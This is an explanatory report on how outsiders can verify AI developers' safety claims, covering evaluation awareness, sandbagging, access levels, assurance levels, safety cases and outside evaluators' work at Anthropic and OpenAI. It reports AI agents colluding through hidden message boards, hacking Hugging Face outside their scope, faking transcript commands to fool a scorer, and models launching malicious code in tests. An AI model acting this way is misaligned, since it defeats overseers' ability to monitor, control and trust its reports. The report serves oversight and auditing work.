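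Järviniemi and colleagues then tried eight models on 100 new simulated scenarios of the same general kind.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
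| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 has a perfect score mostly because it found the attack too difficult, so it might do worse where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 held back for the right reason, but its score may partly reflect recognising the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, though it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked it afterwards. The newer Claude models behaved much better, but they also raised that possibility far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

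XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic gives more credit to its training. The two explanations are compatible, and the held-out test gives some support to Anthropic's. But Anthropic's replication of a similar incident is a reason not to rely on the low rates in the table. In that test, Mythos 5 took harmful actions roughly 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, up from about 1% in a different scenario, and only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

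GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate may instead overstate how often it would attack real people, because in 89% of runs it stated that the responses it was getting were fake. The researchers still advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence, since in July Mythos 5 said just as readily that real people were simulated.

Testers can reduce the problem by building scenarios from records of real use, and they can measure how recognisable their tests are. They can also search a model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion, though Li and colleagues caution that this gives only a minimum estimate, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Developers can look inside the model as well. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's tools found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models.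 In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little idea of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made it better or worse. Without that information, readers can't tell how much less they should trust the audit.

A model that recognises a capability test could also fail it on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how METR checked OpenAI's GPT-5 for this by having an AI system review the model's reasoning and by asking OpenAI a checklist of questions about whether anything could have made the results misleading. METR concluded that strategic underperformance was unlikely. That was a reasonable judgement, but it relied on OpenAI's answers and on the model writing down what it was doing. Testers can also train the model briefly on the tasks it failed,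 since a sudden jump in its score would suggest that it already had the ability. If the score doesn't jump, they still have to judge whether the model failed on purpose.

### When staff already use the model

Testing a model in the week before launch may protect customers, but by then the developer's own staff may have used it for months. Two of the models in Anthropic's incidents were an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and a research model for internal use. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, after missing it in a first search of about 141,000 transcripts.

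Those incidents, like the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face, took place during testing, so a rule that developers must test before internal use would not have prevented them. Testers also need a sealed environment, and in Anthropic's case someone had left the internet connection open by mistake.

A verifier can ask for the dates of a model's first internal use, first test for dangerous capabilities and public release, and check them against the company's logs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the company's review before internal deployment, which gives outsiders something to check. But if a company never mentions a model, outsiders won't know to ask for its dates.

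### Are imperfect tests still worth running?

A regulator that insisted on proof of safety would never approve a model, so defenders of testing argue that a test only has to be good enough to inform a decision alongside other protections. Even a crude test is useful when it finds a problem. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers saw the model deceive them, and it didn't need an upper bound on the model's capabilities or risks to make that decision.

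The usual protection against a misleading pass is a safety margin. If the hypothetical developer thinks a model becomes dangerous when it can solve about 30 exercises, a threshold of 20 leaves room for weak elicitation. But the margin shrinks as models improve. At the pace METR currently reports, time horizons double in less than four months, so a developer that tests twice a year could use up a generous margin between tests.

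Monitoring can catch some of what the tests miss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should rest mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring and incident handling, and less on tests before release. UK AISI's experience partly supports this. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. But XenoSpectrum dates the behaviour from 25 July, so the agents may have been active for up to three days.

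Monitoring and testing can also fail for the same reason. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the kind of behaviour seen in its incidents. But it also tried a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, and that monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from the reasoning that the targets were simulated. A human tester who trusted that reasoning would have made the same mistake. A second layer of protection adds much less if it relies on the same evidence as the first, so monitors that look at what a model does to other computers complement tests better than monitors that read its explanations.

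## What must an outsider see to check a developer's claim?

Suppose the invented developer says at launch, "We tested this model for cyberattack capability before release, and it stayed below our threshold." This claim should reassure people only if seven things are true, and each needs its own evidence.

| What has to be true | Evidence an outsider needs | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The company tested the model it released | Records identifying the exact weights and settings of both versions, or matching scores from both | The developer; anyone with the exercises can rerun them on the released model |
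| The tests ran as described | Test code, complete dated logs, and a rerun of a sample | The developer |
| The testers drew out the model's full ability | A version that doesn't refuse, its written reasoning, permission to train it further, and time to try other methods | The developer has the model; outside evaluators may have better methods |
| The threshold fits the harm | The threat model, the reasons for choosing 20 exercises, the date of that choice, and scores for human experts | The developer; security agencies and firms may know more about real attacks |
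| The safeguards work | Results of attempts to get past them, their error rates, and a list of who uses the model without them | The developer; outside red teams can supply some |
| The company withheld no contrary result | A full list of test runs, computing records to check it against, and interviews with testers | The developer and its staff |
| The conclusion still holds | A log of changes to the model, its tools and its filters, and new test runs after large changes | The developer; customers may notice changes in behaviour |

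In every row, the developer holds evidence needed to check the claim, so even thorough testing of the public product isn't enough. An outsider can use good logs to establish whether the tests ran as described. But whether the threshold fits the harm is partly a matter of judgement, and two honest experts with all the documents might still disagree.

Withheld results are the hardest to rule out, because no single document can show that nothing is missing. An outsider needs a second record that the developer kept for some other purpose. Suppose one full run of the 40 exercises takes 1,000 hours of chip time, and the developer's computing records show that the testing team used 5,000 hours that week. If the developer reported only one run, it has to explain the other 4,000 hours. They may have gone to harmless debugging, but the outsider now knows to ask about them. Brundage and colleagues call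 this compute accounting. They consider it technically difficult and expect auditors to take claims about computing on trust in less demanding audits.

Other safety claims can be divided into parts in much the same way. Apollo Research specialises in testing for models that might try to subvert their own developers. Its paper *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) says a developer must be able to make four claims: training did not reward subversion, strong tests found no tendency towards it, the model never attempted it during internal use, and the company would detect subversive reasoning. Testing a finished model mainly helps to check the second claim. To check the others, an outsider needs records of training, internal use and monitoring.

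### What each kind of access adds, and what it risks

A company could publish all this evidence, but some of it would help attackers or rivals. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an alternative, in which the company gives a team from METR employee-like access, far more than most outsiders get, and METR publishes its conclusions.

The least access an outsider can get is the public interface, which anyone with an account can use. It costs the developer almost nothing, but testers can't easily tell whether a model failed an exercise or a filter stopped it, and request limits may prevent them from running enough attempts. They also start after release, when any harm may already have begun. Even this access carries some risk, because a rival can train a copy of a model on its answers to a large number of questions, as Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) point out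 in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They rated the dangers of each kind of access for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with input from 39 experts and support from Google.

Developers can also give evaluators a version without safeguards by switching off the filters and supplying a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. In the invented developer's case, testing this version would show how many of the 28 exercises failed because the model refused. But a dishonest evaluator, or someone who stole an honest evaluator's password, could use the same version for a real attack.

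Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and these traces help an evaluator distinguish a model that tried and failed from one that refused or held back. Hurel and colleagues say raw reasoning could also help someone copy a model.

All of this is "black-box" access, in which evaluators see only what goes into a model and what comes out. With "grey-box" access, they also see some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. These probabilities can reveal an unlikely answer without thousands of attempts, though they help less with hacking exercises that take hundreds of steps. Evaluators may also be able to train the model further on their own examples, to see whether a little training brings out a hidden ability. But Charnock and colleagues warn that people can use the probabilities to work out a model's size and design, and that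 leaked training examples could show others how to remove its safeguards.

"White-box" access covers a model's weights and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a request. An evaluator can search both for signs that the model knows it is being tested or is concealing an ability. In models with public weights, researchers have used such searches to find harmful behaviour that ordinary questions had not revealed. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried such a search on a closed model. The weights are also the most valuable thing to steal, because a thief can use them to run the model without the company's filters. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

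Evaluators don't need to take away a copy of the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, which lets them run any analysis on the model but not copy its parameters. Hurel and colleagues distinguish reading a model's internals from changing them, and rate permission to change them as the riskiest access because an intruder could plant a hidden fault that affects every later user.

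Training records can show whether the exercises were in the training data, and whether the company kept training the model after the test. A competitor could also learn from them much of how to build a rival model. Charnock and colleagues found no sign that any frontier company had given evaluators more than an outline of its data, such as which topics it had excluded.

Test logs reveal much less about how to build a model, and they bear directly on whether the tests ran as described. Evaluators may currently get only a yes-or-no statement about them. OpenAI, for example, assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. METR had to take OpenAI's word for this, though a false assurance would at least be a definite lie. Hurel and colleagues consider access to test logs relatively safe overall, but they rate an accidental leak of test data as a high risk because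 full logs can contain hazardous biological information or known weaknesses in the filters.

Internal documents, such as release checklists, incident reports and minutes, show who decided what and when. Staff interviews show whether people follow the documents. For example, an interviewer might learn that the testing team asked for another month and did not get it, which the logs may not record. Sharing these sources exposes a company's plans and can create legal trouble for it. Charnock and colleagues also note that an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally pass one company's know-how to another.

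Evaluators have the deepest access when they are "embedded", working inside the company for months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the chronology supports it. Long access gives intruders more time to exploit a stolen password, and a company may forget to close an account when the work ends. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, argues that embedding nevertheless allows stronger security controls.

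More access of one kind doesn't make up for too little of another. An evaluator with the weights and five days to study them may learn less than one with ordinary access and two months. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues think companies could safely offer grey-box access now, along with detailed descriptions of their own tests.

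### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor saw and how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this.

An AAL-1 audit covers one system and usually takes a few weeks, sometimes a few months. The auditor gets black-box access to several versions of the model, with reasoning traces, output probabilities and the option of switching off filters. The company supplies some internal information about the system and lets the auditor interview key staff. A typical conclusion would be "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". The auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, and would probably miss abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, models the company hadn't mentioned, and deliberate concealment.

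An AAL-2 audit takes months and extends to the company's wider practices. The auditor has grey-box access, sees samples of training and test logs, computing records and decision records, and interviews staff across several departments. The auditor uses these to repeat some of the company's tests and check that the audited model is the one customers use. This is the lowest level at which Brundage and colleagues expect an auditor to catch a company that reports only its favourable results. The invented developer would be doing this if it ran its exercises five times and published the lowest score. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively lying.

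At AAL-3, the engagement lasts years, the auditors have white-box access to every model, and no system, process or decision is off limits. Automated monitoring runs throughout, and someone other than the company pays for the audit. The auditors should detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. The audit still depends on trusting that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent.

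At AAL-4, auditors assume the company will cheat if it can. Several independent teams make surprise inspections, and technicians take apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues borrowed the idea from arms control, and think governments might need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Auditors must still trust that nobody has found an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography or invented an entirely new way to cheat.

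In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that the best current practice reached AAL-1. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and wanted the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They thought AAL-2 could be feasible by the middle of the year, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly in early and late 2027 if serious investment began soon. The embedded arrangements that developers have announced since then go beyond AAL-1 in some respects, but access to the building doesn't by itself raise the level, which depends on what auditors use that access to check.

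An audit can also go out of date. A company might connect the model to a new tool or relax a filter the day after the audit, and either change could make an attack easier without altering the weights. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to name the model version, the safety settings and how people access the model, and to lapse or drop a level when any of these changes materially. Nobody has yet agreed how large a change must be to count as material, and reviewing every adjustment would take up nearly all of auditors' time.

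### Safety cases

Logs and interviews don't show by themselves that a model is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. In its own, the invented developer might argue that criminals would gain serious help from the model only if it could do the kind of work in the exercises, that the model solved 12 exercises when the danger begins at about 30, and that nobody is likely to get much more out of it than the testers did. The developer would then conclude that the model does not make serious cyberattacks much more likely.

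This is an "inability" argument, because it relies on what the model can't do. A "control" argument would accept that the model might be capable of harm but claim that the safeguards would prevent it. The main advantage of writing down either argument is that a reviewer can see which steps the conclusion depends on. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls doubts about a safety case "defeaters" and discusses how to combine confidence in its separate parts into confidence in the whole case.

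A reviewer may be fairly confident of each of the seven things in the table and still have little reason to be confident in the conclusion. If the reviewer is 90% sure of each and they are independent, the chance that all seven are true is 0.9^7, or about 48%. They probably aren't independent, since a company that is careless about one may be careless about others. Without any assumption about how they are related, the chance could be anywhere from 30% to 90%.

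*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) is the best worked example of an attack on a safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. It said a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. The company tested Gemini for both and concluded that it lacked at least one, which would be enough to rule out the harm. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the argument for three months.

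They began by asking what the claim meant. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they wrote their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They couldn't tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. These details matter because a test result that is reassuring for a model in a laboratory is much less reassuring for one that can edit Android's code.

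The reviewers then looked for counter-examples to the theory that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. The update passed through ordinary controls without anyone hiding it, and a hostile model with the same access might get a harmful change through too. The reviewers' other example is weaker. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a software error in 2012, but that loss is less than half their financial threshold for severe harm.

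Barrett and colleagues next asked how strongly the test results supported the conclusion. For each piece of evidence, a reviewer can ask whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. DeepMind had also not ruled out that the model was underperforming on purpose. The reviewers declined to put numbers on these judgments because the numbers would have been too subjective.

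Finally, they built three arguments for the opposite conclusion, which they call counter-cases. One was that DeepMind relied too heavily on human oversight, since a model can produce more work than people can check, and tired reviewers tend to approve what a machine suggests. DeepMind had listed several related doubts, but did not say how large they were or why it could accept them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) goes further and argues that DeepMind's case was really a control case because it assumed oversight. The difference matters to a company that builds Gemini into its own product, because it can't count on having DeepMind's supervision.

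The review is a fair test of the document but not of everything DeepMind knew. Barrett and colleagues had limited contact with the company, which may have done some of the missing analysis without publishing it. They also judged the safety case by the standards for a deployment decision, although they couldn't establish whether it had played any part in one. They call the document unusually explicit for the field, which is partly why they found so much to criticise. Everyone else will be worse off if companies conclude that it is safer to publish something vaguer.

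### Is deep access too costly and too dangerous?

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These sums are small compared with the hundreds of millions that a leading model costs to train. Time is a more serious problem. The DeepMind review took four person-months for a single round, with no reply from the company and no second round. Models improve so quickly that a review this slow may describe a model the company has already replaced. Reviewers can save some time by working closely with the developer. Barrett and colleagues say that this would have let them reject the safety case early and ask for the missing material before continuing.

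The LLaMA leak shows that the security objection to outside access is serious. A company can reduce the risk by keeping the model on its own machines, letting each evaluator see only what the task requires, and making passwords expire automatically. Many of its employees already have access to the same material, so a few vetted evaluators under the same rules should add only modestly to the risk. Brundage and colleagues also want to protect auditors, through test environments that stop a developer from watching an auditor's private tests, because the developer could otherwise train its next model to pass them.

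Some of the most useful evidence is also among the less sensitive. An outsider who wants to know whether the invented developer dropped four bad runs needs the logs, the computing records and a talk with the testers, but not the weights. The weights matter more for checking whether the model is hiding an ability. Secret weights are therefore a poor excuse for refusing to show logs. Brundage and colleagues suggest a rule from financial auditing, under which the auditor draws an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses to share evidence without adequate justification.

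### Adequate by what standard?

Nobody has agreed what "adequate" testing is, so an auditor has no standard to audit against. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out an argument that a model lacks the capability for cyberattacks, leaves open how many test set-ups are enough. It describes this kind of uncertainty as perhaps the core challenge for frontier safety cases. Hurel and colleagues report that even "sufficient access" has no settled meaning. More access won't supply the missing standard, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

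But the objection applies to only part of the work. An auditor doesn't need a theory of adequate testing to establish that the company tested the released model, ran the tests it described and reported every result. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) accordingly proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's specific claims. This gives evaluators something definite to check, as long as the developer has claimed more than the bare minimum.

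Judgements about elicitation, thresholds and safeguards need a standard. For now each auditor has to state and defend their own, as Barrett and colleagues did when they defined severe harm, and another auditor may choose a different one. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for companies to embed several evaluation organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff. If one auditor thinks the invented developer's threshold should be 20 exercises and another thinks 10, the model's score of 12 passes with the first and fails with the second, and the public should hear about both judgements.

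## What have outside evaluators found once they were let in?

In 2026 a few outside evaluators had much more access to frontier AI than customers do. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and six days on OpenAI's premises. The UK AI Security Institute tested two of OpenAI's strongest models with their safeguards off. The evaluators checked some specific claims, and METR also described what the companies had withheld from it.

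### Is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI assistance had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company also disclosed that its Claude models wrote a "large majority" of the code it added to its products. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may develop new models faster than it can test them. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which the company updated in the risk report.

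METR read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic sounded less certain than in the public one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought that figure more likely too high than too low. But it also considered it plausible that the true overall figure was above two. The public sentence fairly stated the central estimate but left out the doubt, and only someone with the private copy could have noticed the omission.

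METR (2026) had already concluded in May that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR objected to the survey's sample size and framing, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

For the new assessment, METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and that METR took no payment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic supplied, which included training metrics, the computing used in each area of training, benchmark scores for internal models,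 Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up and forecasts for a future model. METR also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask for or get access to the unreleased models. On the assurance levels described earlier, METR saw some of the records that belong to AAL-2 but did not do the hands-on testing that belongs to AAL-1.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. For models Anthropic never released, the launch date is the day most employees got access. Mowshowitz points out that someone could argue from the public models alone that there was a single jump in capability with no lasting change of pace, but that the internal models make this argument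 very hard to defend.

The 95% confidence interval for the figure of 1.9, which runs from 1.5 to 2.8, understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

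Most of the METR team estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had become "about twice as fast", partly because of evidence other than benchmarks, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI assistance now accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In interviews, one researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more of them, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which is consistent with its criticism of the February survey. Faster individual work may not speed up progress by the same amount, because an experiment that is quick to write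 may still have to wait for a training run and may not produce useful results.

In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa reports that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 by METR's calculation, and that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The wording mattered because Anthropic had told the public which side of the threshold it was on, and a measurement of 1.97 is indistinguishable from 2.

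Anthropic's claim about how much AI was speeding up its research was specific enough to check. If the company had said only that AI was making its research "significantly faster", METR would have had nothing to correct. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies seldom make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

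### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. As a result, readers can't check most of the assessment for themselves. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

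Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most alarming conclusion in the assessment. According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so the public has to judge the conclusion without seeing much of the argument.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Anthropic's reason is better than most appeals to commercial secrecy, because people who worry about the pace of AI development would not want methods for speeding it up to spread. But it could justify hiding nearly any good evidence on the subject.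 Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Publishing everything would not have settled the question either, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. A second group of experts might still have interpreted it differently, but outsiders cannot find out whether they would have. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would at least let people the company did not choose read the full report.

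METR published both papers on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The policy applies whether the company observes such a speed-up or expects one, and Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and on future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It reached the conclusion METR had thought plausible without conceding that its own August report was wrong. The timing suggests that METR's assessment had some influence, though Anthropic had the same data and may have reached this conclusion anyway. If METR is right about the July models, Anthropic met an early-warning threshold nearly four months before it told the public.

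### Six days at OpenAI

METR's other large investigation followed an incident at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was running its models on ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent must use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some of the agents went on to hack Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI brought in two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to work out what the agents had done and why. Their findings are in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

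The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they started looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages and began leaving messages there by creating folders. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They did not submit it directly because they believed an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so submitting the flag directly would have worked.

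The agents spent days on elaborate schemes to fool this check. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others sacrificed their own tasks to run risky experiments for the group. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, although their written reasoning shows they knew it was out of scope. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers was a lesser motive. Securing the answer keys alone would therefore have left their main reason for attacking in place.

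METR also found that the agents had built tools that made a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked commands. All the examples METR saw were small trials, and the agents were trying to trick the scorer, not people, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better-hidden cases. An auditor who gets complete, dated logs from a developer therefore also has to ask whether the model could have altered them. In October METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

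There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for the investigators to read in six days, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI had been testing when the incident began, to search for faked commands. These searches missed some cases that the investigators found in other ways. The work used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues expect an entire AAL-1 audit to cost that much, while this investigation concerned a single incident.

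The original plan was for two days on site. OpenAI invited the team back twice, for two days each time, after METR questioned how the company had compiled the data and pointed out gaps in it. The later visits greatly expanded the report and corrected some mistakes. For instance, the investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of one of the agents' projects, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. OpenAI deserves credit for sharing more data when METR asked. Without the extra visits, the public might not have known what the report lacked or got wrong.

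### Questions METR could not ask

The day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a description of what a good investigation of such an incident requires. According to The Decoder's summary, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, METR got answers from staff and most of the transcripts. It could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers.

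OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. That left out the unsanctioned message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked METR to add. Three questions that a regulator would probably want to ask first were out of scope: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.

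OpenAI's redactions were much lighter than Anthropic's. METR's private report included more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed it to publish 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, apart from the redactions noted in the text.

METR disclosed in a footnote that its staff knew a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. Any evaluator who needs an invitation to come back is under the same pressure. METR's staff stand by their substantive conclusions, but a reader can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

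Later that year, OpenAI let a METR employee and a Redwood employee spend three weeks attacking the system it uses to catch misbehaving AI agents inside the company. METR says they found a number of new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March had also revealed several. Neither company had found these weaknesses itself. Such exercises test whether a company's safeguards work as the company believes they do.

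### A government test of OpenAI's rating

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that testers can attack without causing harm. This one represented a company with hardened defences. The institute had not deliberately planted a way in, so the models had to find weaknesses themselves, and both did original security research in the process.

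Both of OpenAI's models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, so an attacker with $100,000 could pay for almost 600 attempts. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. Progress has been quick, since the first model to beat even the institute's small and weakly defended test network, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, did so only in April.

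The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. It also disclosed that a set-up error had given the models more initial access than intended. Most of the testing mistakes described earlier make a model look safer than it is, but this one makes a model look more dangerous. An attacker who starts with nothing might find the network harder to break into, though real attackers often start with something, such as a stolen password. Because the institute disclosed the error, readers can decide how much to discount the result.

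OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for cyber capability, its highest level, and the institute says the results support that rating. A company has less reason to exaggerate its model's dangers than to play them down, although sceptics sometimes suspect developers of exaggerating them as advertising. Testing by a government laboratory with nothing to sell is a good check on that suspicion. The same kind of test would be even more valuable for a claim that a model is *below* a threshold, because a company gains most from being wrong in that case.

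The institute tested the models with safeguards off, so the test can't show whether OpenAI has put in place the stricter safeguards that its framework requires for a "Critical" model. The institute measured the danger that those safeguards have to contain, and finding out whether they contain it would require a separate test.

### The terms of access

Until recently, a developer could often stop an evaluator from publishing. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR had access to the model for ten business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

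The following month, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their entire review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even an unused veto can affect a report, though, because the reviewers know about it while they write.

By then Anthropic had announced better terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that since October the company has given six METR employees access much like that of its own staff, with company equipment, a workspace and internal tools. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting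 firm Accenture. Evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

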